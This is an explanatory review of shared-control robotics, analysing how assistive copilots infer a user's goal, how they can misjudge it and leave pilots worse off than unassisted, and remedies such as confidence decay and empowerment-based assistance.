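# When assistance hurts: copilots that misjudge the user's goal in shared control

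## What shared control is and how its benefit or harm is measured

In shared control, a person's commands and a machine's commands jointly determine what a device does. Many roboticists call it shared autonomy, and the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably. The idea dates back to at least 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise commands (Dragan and Srinivasa, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, 2012). Engineers have since built shared control into wheelchairs, drones, surgical robots and robotic arms for people with disabilities.

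The person is called the pilot and the assisting system the copilot, terms that later researchers adopted from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The pilot knows the goal, but the copilot usually has to infer it from the pilot's commands and can infer it wrongly. The pilot may then do worse than with no help, or may still benefit, but less than with a better copilot. Many studies can't distinguish between these outcomes because they can establish only that one copilot beats another.

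### The control loop

Steering a robot arm by joystick toward one of three cups on a table is difficult because a joystick has fewer axes than the arm has ways of moving. In a feeding experiment reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the pilot had a two-axis joystick and had to switch among three modes, each of which controlled a different subset of the arm's movements.

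With a copilot, each cycle of control begins when the pilot pushes the stick. The copilot compares the push with what a person heading for each cup would probably do and updates its estimate of the goal, a step called goal inference. It then plans a movement toward the most likely cup. An arbitration rule sets how much the pilot's command and the copilot's plan each contribute, and the arm moves. The pilot sees where the hand has gone and pushes the stick again, perhaps to undo part of what the copilot did. Javdani and colleagues ran this cycle fifty times a second. Each push is therefore both a steering command and new evidence about the goal, but a copilot that treats its own movements as the pilot's can grow more confident in a wrong goal.

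Asking the pilot to state a goal doesn't always work well. Goals often form a continuum, such as the exact spot on which to put a cup down, and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work in which explicit communication made the collaboration less effective. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that some people who control a device through a brain–machine interface may be unable to state a goal at all. Waiting for a confident prediction, however, delays assistance. In the feeding experiment, where the pilot wanted one particular bite from a plate, a copilot that waited took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and assisted only 31 percent of the time.

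### Blending commands and inferring goals

The commonest arbitration rule is a weighted average:

executed command = w × pilot's command + (1 − w) × copilot's command

Here w is the user's share, a number between 0 and 1. The meaning of α varies between papers. Dragan and Srinivasa, and more recently Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use α for the copilot's share, so w = 1 − α. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use it for the user's share in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, so w = α.

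Suppose the pilot wants the left cup and commands 10 centimetres per second to the left, while the copilot favours the right cup and commands the same speed to the right. At w = 0.8 the arm still moves left, at 6 centimetres per second. At w = 0.5 it stands still. At w = 0.3 it moves right at 4 centimetres per second. If 10 centimetres per second is the stick's maximum, the pilot cannot bring the arm to the left cup until w rises or the copilot's estimate changes.

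Many systems lower w as the copilot's confidence in its predicted goal rises; *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a recent example. The measure of confidence can be the probability of the goal or simply the distance to it. In the distance rule that Zurek and colleagues used as a baseline, w is the distance to the predicted goal divided by a fixed threshold, capped at 1. If the threshold is 40 centimetres and the hand is 10 centimetres from the predicted cup, the pilot keeps a share of 0.25. The rule depends on a goal becoming more likely as the hand approaches it, which isn't true when the route to one cup passes close to another.

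Instead of blending commands, a copilot can intervene, replacing the pilot's command at one moment (w = 0) and otherwise leaving it alone (w = 1). Some copilots also work without an explicit list of goals. The one in *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) learns from demonstrations and shifts the pilot's command toward what the demonstrators did. A setting controls how closely it follows the pilot versus the demonstrations. The movements of such a copilot can still suit a goal the pilot does not have.

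To infer a goal from joystick pushes, a copilot needs a measure of how good each push is. The usual measure is the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). A push to the left has a high Q-value if the goal is the left cup and a low one if it is the right cup. The Q-value also depends on the policy, so a risky move can have a high Q-value if an expert takes over afterwards and a low one if a beginner does.

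The standard model of the pilot, known as noisily rational, then says that better actions for a goal are exponentially more likely:

P(command | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q-value of the command for that goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all possible commands makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β expresses how consistently the pilot chooses well. At β = 0 every command is equally likely, and as β grows the model approaches a pilot who never errs. Zurek and colleagues report that inference-based systems have typically fixed β at 1. Both they and Javdani and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the sign. The copilot uses Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from this model. It multiplies the previous probability of each goal by the probability of the observed command under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one.

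Suppose the cups stand at left, centre and right, the stick can be pushed in each of those directions, and a push loses one unit of Q-value for every position by which it misses the goal. With β = 1 and no initial preference among the cups, one push to the left raises the probability of the left cup from 33 to 69 percent, and a second raises it to 89 percent. The estimate changes fast enough to be useful, but also fast enough for two careless pushes to mislead the copilot.

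### Four ways to misjudge the pilot

Even with all three cups on its list, the copilot can favour the wrong one. This can happen to any system that plans its help for the single most likely goal, such as the one in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), and the pilot may not notice at first. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an arm that sets off toward a tissue in a direction that could equally lead to a cup. The pilot cannot easily detect the misunderstanding until the arm has clearly left the intended path, and correcting it then takes substantial input.

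The pilot's true goal may be missing from the copilot's list of possible goals. For example, the pilot may want to pour the cup into the sink when the copilot considers only places to reach for. Fu and colleagues stress that the true goal has to be on the list, since a copilot reasons only over the goals listed. More evidence does not necessarily help, because the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one whatever the pilot does. A listed goal can look nearly certain merely because the others fit the pilot's commands even worse.

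The pilot's goal can change during the task, as when the pilot starts toward one cup, finds the path blocked and turns to another. Javdani and colleagues assume a fixed goal, as many models do. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) observe that an estimator built on this assumption can get stuck on the first target, while one that is too sensitive to changes makes the assistance switch back and forth between two candidates.

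A copilot can pursue the right goal in a way the pilot doesn't want. It might head for the correct cup but grip the rim when the pilot wanted the handle, or move faster than the pilot likes. Dragan and Srinivasa treat predicting how the pilot wants to reach a goal as a separate step from predicting the goal. People who tested the copilot of Reddy and colleagues found that it stabilised flight too aggressively, which slowed the descent. Whether an error of this kind counts as a wrong goal depends on how finely the designer defines the goals. The system built by Contreras and colleagues also infers the grasp approach, so there a wrong grip counts as a wrong inference.

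Two other problems can look like a misjudged goal, but better goal inference would not fix them. A faulty camera may locate the correct cup 10 centimetres from its true position, so the arm misses even though the copilot has inferred the right goal. A pilot who has come to rely on automation may stop watching and fail to catch a mistake, whatever its cause. Either problem can add to the harm when the copilot does misjudge the goal.

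### Two comparisons

The unassisted baseline is the same pilot's performance on the same task with no copilot. If the pilot does worse than this with a copilot, the copilot did harm. The gap between the pilot's performance with that copilot and with a better one measures how much help the pilot went without. The figures in this table are invented percentages of successful attempts.

| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot A | Copilot B |
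|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 65 | 80 |
| Intermediate | 60 | 80 | 87 |
| Skilled | 97 | 89 | 97 |
| Average | 59 | 78 | 88 |

Copilot A raises average success by 19 points but lowers the skilled pilot's by 8. All three pilots do worse with A than with copilot B, but only the skilled pilot would do better without a copilot. A study that compared A with B and had no unassisted condition would find A worse for all three and could not show that it harms only the skilled pilot. A study that reported only averages would miss that harm, and its result would depend on whom it recruited. In a group of novices and skilled pilots, A raises the average until about 85 percent of the group is skilled. These differences between pilots are one reason to let the user's share of control vary with the person. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from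 a user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself.

Comparison with an unassisted condition can change how results are interpreted. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) reports a laboratory study of robotic navigation through blood vessels. Operators who controlled the robot directly, with no AI, succeeded in 95 percent of runs. One AI mode succeeded in 38 percent, full autonomy in 23 percent, and the other robotic modes with AI help in 92 to 97 percent. The better modes therefore made little difference to success, and the 38 percent mode was far worse than no AI. These figures do not show how many of the failures came from a misjudged goal.

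A fair baseline must also account for people improving with practice, so Reddy and colleagues varied the order in which participants flew with and without the copilot.

### What studies measure

Success usually means reaching the pilot's intended goal. Crashes and timeouts need to be counted separately, because a copilot can prevent crashes by never letting the task finish. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), eight people played a landing game with a constantly active copilot. Crashes became rare, but 13.8 percent of flights ran out of time, compared with none without help. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* measures time to completion only for successful runs, which can mislead because a copilot that fails on the slow, difficult cases will look fast.

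Researchers commonly measure effort by the amount of joystick input. Zurek and colleagues measured it relative to direct control, along with the path's smoothness and its distance from the intended path. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) count how often the copilot overrides the pilot and treat a low rate as a proxy for a good experience. The proxy is rough because a single override at the wrong moment can make the task fail.

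Researchers use questionnaires to measure how much control people feel they have. McMahan and colleagues asked participants, "How in control did you feel when performing this task?", on a scale of 1 to 5. They separately asked how much participants believed their inputs had affected the craft's path, because a beginner may feel out of control even when flying alone.

### The Lunar Lander game

Several of the studies use the video game Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft starts at the top of a two-dimensional screen with a random push and the player has to set it down gently with a main engine and two side engines. Under the standard rules in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the score rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more level, and falls slightly whenever an engine fires. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The pad is always in the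 same place, so neither the player nor a copilot has to guess the goal in the standard game.

For shared control, Reddy and colleagues moved the landing site to a random horizontal position in each round. Two flags mark the site for the pilot, but the copilot's data do not include its position. The pilot chooses among six commands (steer left, steer right or neither, with the main engine on or off). A round lasts at most 20 seconds (1,000 steps at 50 steps a second) and ends early if the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. Reddy and colleagues also strengthened the craft's legs because human players found the original game too hard. Yoneda and colleagues and McMahan and colleagues used a version in which the engines take continuous commands, and in McMahan and colleagues' experiments the landing site is one of nine. The game suits the subject because help with keeping the craft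 upright is useful for every landing site, while help with steering left or right is useful only for some.

Many of the pilots in these studies are programs. Each typically starts as an expert policy that knows the landing site, and the researchers then impair it so that it sometimes acts at random (a noisy pilot) or tends to repeat its last action (a laggy pilot). McMahan and colleagues used such pilots to get real figures like those in the invented table. A constantly active copilot raised the noisy pilot's success rate from 21 to 75 percent and the laggy pilot's from 61 to 92 percent, but lowered the unimpaired expert's from 100 to 93.3 percent. The expert crashed or left the screen in only 0.3 percent of assisted flights, so nearly all its failed flights must have ended in a timeout or a landing outside the flags, as one would expect if the copilot flew well but misjudged where the pilot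 wanted to go.

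## How a wrong guess takes hold: mathematical analyses

### Certain and wrong

A copilot that infers goals by Bayes' rule can become almost certain of a goal the pilot doesn't have. Suppose its model includes only goals A and B, but the pilot wants C. On the way to C, the pilot gives ten commands. The model assigns each command a probability of 0.10 if the pilot is heading for A and 0.05 if the pilot is heading for B, so each command doubles the odds in favor of A. If A and B started out equally probable, the odds after ten commands are 1,024 to 1, and A has a probability of 99.9 percent.

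A pilot heading for A would have given commands with a likelihood of 0.40. Over ten commands, A therefore explains the pilot's behaviour about a million times (4 to the tenth power) worse than it would if A were the pilot's goal. The 99.9 percent doesn't show this because it reflects only how A compares with B. A copilot that took fifty stick readings a second and treated each as separate evidence would count ten commands in a fifth of a second. But successive readings largely repeat one another, so they carry much less information than multiplying their likelihoods implies.

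*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, probability concentrates, as data accumulate, near the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. In the example, A and B are both bad explanations, but B is worse, so probability concentrates on A. The theorem assumes a random sample from one fixed distribution, but a pilot's commands change as the arm moves, so it applies to shared control only roughly.

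A copilot may become convinced of one of two equally bad explanations instead of staying undecided. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a coin whose rate of heads is assumed to be either 20 or 80 percent. If the coin is in fact fair, both candidates are equally wrong, but a Bayesian can still end up strongly convinced of one of them. Each head multiplies the odds on the 80 percent candidate by four, and each tail divides them by four. Ten more heads than tails is quite ordinary after 100 tosses, and gives that candidate odds of a million to one. Similarly, if a pilot is steering for a point midway between A and B, small wobbles of the hand could convince the copilot that the goal is one of them.

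Zurek and colleagues reproduced the problem on a simulated robot arm by moving it along the best path to a goal missing from the copilot's list. The probability of one listed goal quickly approached 1, although a separate measure of how well each goal explained the movement stayed low. They then applied a rule that raises the copilot's share from 0, when all goals are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain, and the pilot's share fell to zero. In the example with A and B, the same rule would leave the pilot a share of 0.002. The 2026 system in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* measures confidence by the gap between the two most probable goals, which is 0.998 in that example, so its confidence can also be high when no listed goal explains the movement well. Zurek and colleagues proposed setting the shares by how well the best goal fits the commands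 in absolute terms.

### Pushing against the copilot

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on the user share w. When the pilot and copilot push in opposite directions at equal speed, as in the earlier example with the cups, net speed toward the pilot's goal is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, times the pilot's unassisted speed. This factor is 0.6 when w is 0.8, 0 when w is 0.5 and −0.6 when w is 0.2. While the two disagree, any share below 1 therefore leaves the pilot worse off than with no copilot. Even at 0.8, a pilot opposed the whole way would need two-thirds more time.

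If the copilot pushes k times as fast as the pilot, the standstill comes at w = k/(k + 1), so a copilot twice as fast can stop a pilot who holds two-thirds of the control. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending cannot hold the arm still against every possible command unless the copilot directly opposes whatever the pilot does, with exactly the share that cancels it. Otherwise, some command will move the arm, but the pilot may still be unable to move it toward their goal. For example, if the copilot pulls steadily toward A at full speed and w is 0.2, the pilot can vary the arm's speed toward A between 0.6 and 1 times the maximum along the line between A and the pilot's goal, but can't reverse it.

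Averaging can also produce a movement that suits neither command. If the pilot steers left round a post and the copilot steers right, averaging the two commands equally can send the arm into the post. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) derived linear blending from a broader probabilistic model, as a special case that requires the pilot and the copilot each to favour a single course. He proved that blending is in general suboptimal when judged on agreeability, safety and efficiency together. The proof does not show whether blending is worse than no help.

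The analysis so far holds w fixed. If w depends on the copilot's confidence, the pilot can overcome the copilot by changing its estimate of the goal. Suppose the pilot wants B, but ten early commands have put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of A, and each corrective push now doubles the odds on B. Let w be 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities. After eight pushes, the odds still favor A by 4 to 1, w is 0.4, and the arm is still drifting toward A. The ninth push cuts the odds to 2 to 1, raises w to 0.67 and turns the arm around, so the pilot has to keep correcting through eight pushes that seem to have no effect.

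A pilot who wants C cannot give evidence for it. Under this rule, the pilot could still regain full control by making A and B look equally likely, but that is a strange thing to have to do and may mean steering somewhere other than C.

### Acting on the whole distribution

The resistance described so far comes from a copilot that picks the likeliest goal and helps with that one. Javdani and colleagues designed hindsight optimization to avoid the choice. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which some of the relevant facts are hidden; here the hidden fact is the pilot's goal. An exact solution takes too much computation, so at each step the copilot scores every action by its average value over the goals:

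score of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × Q-value of the action for that goal)

The copilot takes the action with the highest score, observes the pilot's next command, updates the probabilities and repeats. The Q-values are computed as if the copilot will know the goal from the next step onward, which explains the term "hindsight". The copilot therefore never acts only to find out what the pilot wants.

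Suppose A lies ahead to the left and B ahead to the right, and the actions have these invented Q-values:

| Action | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | Score at 60% A, 40% B | Score at 99.9% A, 0.1% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −2 | −0.8 | −0.002 |
| Forward | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right | −2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.998 |
| Back | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the probability of A is 60 percent, a copilot that followed its best guess would turn left. Hindsight optimization goes forward, which is useful for both goals, and turns left only once the probability of A passes 85 percent. The pilot gets help early and has time to correct the estimate. This requires a good compromise between the goals. If going forward had a cost of 1.1 instead of 0.3, hindsight optimization would never choose it, and the copilot would turn left as soon as A was slightly more likely.

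The method offers little protection when the true goal is not on the copilot's list. If the true goal, C, lies behind the arm, the pilot needs the action "back", which scores worst whatever probabilities the copilot assigns to A and B, because it is useless for both. Even when the copilot is completely uncertain between A and B, it moves the arm forward. Once it is 99.9 percent sure of A, the average is almost the value for A alone, so it turns left, as a copilot with a single guess would. Zurek and colleagues make the same point about planning in expectation.

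In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) use the full probability distribution over goals to set the copilot's share of control. They derive that the best share falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and grows as obstacles and other constraints tighten. They also argue that choosing the share to suit only the likeliest goal loses expected performance. The loss is zero if every goal calls for the same share, and otherwise grows with the square of the differences between the shares. The result about uncertainty must need some further condition, since a copilot that grows surer of a goal requiring little help ought to help less. Both results also average over the copilot's own probabilities, which is a bigger limitation here. If the copilot wrongly gives goal A a probability of 99.9 percent, almost no uncertainty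 remains, so under this analysis it should assist strongly toward a goal the pilot doesn't want.

### The copilot as a machine the pilot has to steer

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, set aside the question of how pilots behave and ask what any pilot could make the assisted robot do. They treat the hindsight optimization copilot as a dynamical system, meaning something whose internal state changes over time in response to inputs. The input is the pilot's command. The state is a list of scores, one for each goal, equal to the logarithm of that goal's probability. The output is the movement of the arm, and in this version the copilot's chosen action alone moves it, with no blending. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the choice of action, the state changes by simple addition:

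new score = old score + log-likelihood of the latest command under that goal

Control engineers call this a pure integrator, and its output grows without limit under a constant input. In the earlier example, the odds on A double with every command toward A, long after more confidence could be useful. Aronson and Short call this runaway goal confidence. If the pilot switches to B after 100 commands toward A, it takes another 100 equally strong commands toward B to bring the odds back to even. The copilot therefore responds most slowly to the pilot who has pursued the old goal longest. The same delay occurs when the pilot's goal is fixed, as the original algorithm assumes, if the first commands were mistaken.

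Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old score by a constant k, between 0 and 1, before adding the new evidence:

new score = k × old score + log-likelihood of the latest command under that goal

With k = 0.9 and commands that each double the odds, the odds on A level off at 1,024 to 1 however long the pilot steers toward A. Seven commands toward B are then enough to reverse them. The adjustment also discounts good evidence, so if the commands favour neither goal for a while, the copilot's estimate drifts back toward even odds. If C is missing from the copilot's set of goals, the adjustment does not add it, and a pilot heading for C can still drive the odds on A to 1,024 to 1. Aronson and Short left testing with users to future work.

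Fu and colleagues limit confidence more directly, by capping the probability of any goal at 95 percent. With a single rival, that means odds of 19 to 1, which five commands of the same strength would reverse. Their copilot also deals with missing goals. A language model proposes new goals as the scene changes, and the copilot stops assisting when the pilot's commands point more than 90 degrees away from what every listed goal would require. The second check is loose, since the copilot would treat an unlisted goal 60 degrees off the direction of A as A. But the copilot's share is never more than 0.1, so even if it directly opposed the pilot at equal speed, the pilot would keep 80 percent of the unassisted speed.

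Aronson and Short also analyze actions that the pilot can't obtain at all. An action is Pareto-optimal if no other action is at least as good for every listed goal and better for at least one. Hindsight optimization selects only Pareto-optimal actions, so in the table above, no command will make it go back.

Aronson and Short show that, in open space, the copilot always moves the arm toward a set point, the average of the goal positions weighted by their probabilities. If goal A is at 0 centimetres, goal B is at 40 and A has a probability of 75 percent, the set point is at 10 centimetres. The pilot's commands move the arm only indirectly, by shifting the probabilities and therefore the set point. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control.

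If C lies on the line between A and B, at 10 centimetres, a pilot who wants C can hold the arm there by keeping the odds on A at 3 to 1. Aronson and Short report that people in one of their earlier experiments found such balancing points by intuition. If C lies off the line, no sequence of commands will bring the arm to C and keep it there. With more goals, the reachable region is their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If the arm is outside this region, the copilot drives it inward whatever the pilot does.

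In this model, a pilot who could have driven to C alone cannot reach it with the copilot. This result depends on the copilot having complete control of the arm. If the pilot's command also moved the arm, the pilot could leave the hull given a large enough share of the control.

### A convergence bound and a way out of the wrong goal

*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) analysed a copilot that blends the user's commands with its own. A learned decoder also turns pushes on a simple joystick into movements of a many-jointed arm. The meaning of a push changes with the copilot's confidence about the goal. While the copilot is uncertain, the user might push left or right to choose between two cups. Once it is confident of one cup, the same pushes might let the user choose between gripping it from the top and from the side.

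Let e be the distance from the arm to the pilot's true goal and b the probability the copilot gives that goal. Let h be the largest movement a decoded command can produce, and r the distance to the furthest of the other goals. The copilot's own command is the probability-weighted average of the displacements to the goals. Jeon and colleagues use half the squared distance as a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady fall shows that a system is converging. With equal shares for pilot and copilot, they find that the distance is sure to shrink whenever

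b × e > h + (1 − b) × r

The left side is the pull toward the true goal, and the right side is the strongest opposing pull that the pilot's command and the other goals could produce. Dividing by b gives the radius within which the arm is guaranteed to come of the goal. If h is 5 centimetres and r is 40 centimetres, the radius is 5 centimetres when b is 1, 10 when b is 0.9, and 50 when b is 0.5, which is more than the distance to the other goals. When b is 0.001, the radius exceeds 400 metres. The bound holds regardless of the pilot's skill, even for a pilot who always steers the wrong way, but it guarantees almost nothing when the copilot is confidently wrong.

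In that case, the same mathematics implies that a copilot highly confident in cup A will confine the arm to a region around A. The pilot can get out only if some stick push still moves the arm strongly toward B. The decoder may no longer offer such a push, because it now maps every push to a way of gripping A.

Jeon and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective. For each situation they compute what proportion of the available pushes serves each goal, and they reward the entropy of those proportions, which is highest when the pushes serve all goals equally. The quantity to minimise is

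loss = squared error in reproducing the demonstrations + λ × sum over goals of (p × log p)

where p is a goal's proportion and λ sets how much the new term counts. With two cups, the sum is 0 if every push leads to the same cup and −0.69 if the pushes split evenly. A decoder that keeps both cups within reach thus gets a lower loss, at some cost in accuracy if λ is large.

Jeon and colleagues tested the entropy term with simulated pilots who headed for one of two cups, changed to the other partway through and from then on chose their pushes almost perfectly. Pilots who switched late could get away from the first cup only if the decoder had been trained with the entropy term. These pilots had an advantage over people because they chose each push by calculating what the decoder would do with it at the copilot's current level of confidence, whereas a person has to discover that the stick now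 works differently. The researchers also ran a study with ten people, but it didn't compare decoders trained with and without the entropy term.

The term covers only the goals on the list. When a cup was absent from the training demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues had to give the system the cup's position and translate the situation into an equivalent one at a familiar cup. The final error was then about 11 percent of the distance between the two cups. Without the translation, the arm reached only the familiar cup.

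### Pilots who respond to the copilot

Most of these problems would not arise if the copilot were guaranteed to guess correctly. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), derives a probabilistic guarantee by arranging the objects on a table so that the pilot's early movements distinguish the goals. For each pair of goals, they calculate how clearly the expected path favours the true one and subtract an allowance for joystick noise. If the result is positive for every pair, the copilot identifies the goal with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. In simulations with two to five objects, the best arrangements met this condition and the copilot was always right, compared with 88 to 100 percent of the time for random arrangements. With eight objects, even the best arrangement failed the condition, and the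 copilot was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random arrangements.

The guarantee requires a complete list of goals and a pilot who has one fixed goal, pushes straight toward it and makes only random errors. The assumption that errors are random is doubtful once the copilot starts to act. Hindsight optimization has a similar weakness, because its formula for the likelihood of a command includes the arm's position and the goal but not the copilot's recent actions. Suppose the pilot wants A and the copilot correctly drives toward A, but too fast. The pilot pulls back on the stick to slow the arm. A pilot working alone would rarely pull away from A unless heading somewhere else, so the copilot counts the correction as evidence for B.

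Random noise tends to average out over many commands, but a habit of braking doesn't, so even a sensible pilot's commands can add up to stronger and stronger evidence for the wrong goal. Refitting the model to pilots who brake would remove this error, but it would also change how the copilot moves. Because users keep adapting to changes in the system, as Aronson and Short point out, the refitted model may soon be out of date too.

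## Simulations that compare guessing the goal with widening the user's options

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a copilot that tries to widen the range of things a person can do next, whatever their goal. Because it doesn't infer a goal, it can't infer the wrong one. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the goal may open door B instead. The *AvE* copilot would open both B and C. It would leave door A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

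### Measuring a person's options

To decide which doors are worth opening, the copilot needs a number for how much a person can influence. Du and colleagues use empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define as the most information that actions could carry about the states they lead to:

empowerment of state s = max over p of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, S′ is the state after the last action, and p is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the end state:

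I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. The distribution p is used only to score the state, so nobody has to act according to it, and the formula doesn't include the person's goal.

If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment, the measure of a person's options, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different end states the person can reach. Suppose a person on a grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. One move from open floor can end in five cells, which gives 2.32 bits. A corner allows three cells (1.58 bits), and a person with a block on every side has only the current cell (0 bits). If a copilot moves one of those blocks away, the person can stay or step out, which gives 1 bit. Two moves from open floor allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell, so there are only 13 end cells and the value is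 3.7 bits.

A pilot has less empowerment when the robot responds unreliably. Suppose a pilot can send a robot left or right. If the robot always obeys, the pilot has 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, the pilot has only 0.19 bits, even though the robot still ends up in one of the same two places.

### A reward that doesn't mention the goal

Du and colleagues train the copilot by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is

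reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers aims that don't depend on what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. The constant c sets the weight given to empowerment.

Computing empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are almost ten million ten-step sequences. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani introduced an estimate that samples only some of the sequences. Du and colleagues simplified this further for machines that move continuously, where counting distinct states makes no sense. They simulate a handful of random futures from the current state and use the variance of the end states as their estimate.

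The substitute takes little enough computation to use while a person is playing, but it measures how much the outcomes vary, whatever the cause. In the left-or-right example, the robot's position varies equally under random commands whether it always follows them or always ignores them, so the substitute gives both robots the same score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is small and equal everywhere.

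### The person behind the blocks

Du and colleagues compared their copilot with goal inference on a grid containing blocks and a simulated person. The person heads straight for a goal cell but can't move blocks. The copilot can move a block into any free neighbouring cell, and it sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. The copilot never alters the person's own steps, so this isn't shared control in the strict sense. In one scenario, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the person in the centre. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with the average number of steps in those trials in brackets.

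| Copilot | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100 (4.1) | 100 (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, true goal included | 100 (4.35) | 100 (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, true goal missing | 92 (4.51) | 55 (3.3) |
| Infers it with every cell a candidate | 90 (4.35) | 50 (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100 (5.24) | 100 (4.8) |
| Maximises the spread of end states | 99 (8.79) | 100 (6.71) |

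Leaving the true goal off the list cut success in the centre from 100 to 55 percent, as analyses of incomplete goal sets would suggest. But a complete list didn't help when it was very long. When every cell was a candidate, the person still reached the true goal only half the time. A step north is consistent with every goal to the north, so the copilot has to start moving blocks before it can tell most of the candidates apart.

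The failures came from a deadlock. A copilot that was mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Because the person had stopped moving, the copilot got no new evidence, kept its estimate and left the block there until time ran out. In the mathematical examples, further commands could correct a wrong estimate when the true goal was on the list, but here the copilot's mistake stopped the commands. Waiting beside a block could also help identify the goal, but only for a copilot that modeled how blocked people behave.

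The empowerment copilot avoided the deadlock because a block next to the person reduces the person's options wherever the goal is. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment during the deadlock would have freed the goal, and suggest combining the two methods. The substitute for empowerment that needs less computation failed once in the corner, also by blocking the goal.

Empowerment was reliable but slower than goal inference from a short, correct list. The step counts leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 for the copilot with every cell on its list covers only the half of its trials that succeeded. The fairest comparison is between copilots that always succeeded, and in the centre the person needed 2.57 steps with goal inference from a short, correct list and 4.8 with empowerment. Du and colleagues therefore recommend goal inference when the list is small and correct.

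The grid simulation doesn't measure whether a copilot leaves people worse off than they would be without one. A person with a block on every side can't get out alone, so even a copilot that succeeds half the time is a large improvement on no copilot. When it fails, the person is still trapped. A copilot would do real harm if it put a block on the goal of someone who could have walked there unaided, but Du and colleagues highlighted the trapped cases because assistance matters most in them.

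Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, compared assistance with a person working alone. They trained small language models to infer a person's goal, and a helper used those inferences to fetch objects in a simulated home. A helper that pursued random goals slowed the simulated person by 2.2 percent. The best trained model gave a speedup of 19.1 percent, which fell to 10.3 percent when it kept only its most likely guess. In a second task, assembling coloured blocks, two large commercial models gave no speedup because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

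Wrong guesses did little harm in these tests, probably because the helper had its own body and, unlike a copilot that blends its commands with the user's, mostly stayed out of the way. The trained model also sped up 12 human participants by 19.7 percent compared with working alone.

### Adding empowerment to a copilot that guesses

Du and colleagues also ran Lunar Lander, where the pilot and copilot share one machine. In training, both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, which they had to learn to infer from the pilot's last 20 commands. One copilot also earned a bonus for the spread of end positions over ten random futures, so the test compared guessing alone with guessing plus widening options.

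The pilots were programs with different handicaps. The noisy pilot gave a wrong command 30 percent of the time, and the laggy pilot repeated its last command 85 percent of the time. A third steered toward the site but never fired the main engine, and a fourth did nothing. The table shows the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind.

| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
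|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| No main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| No commands | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |

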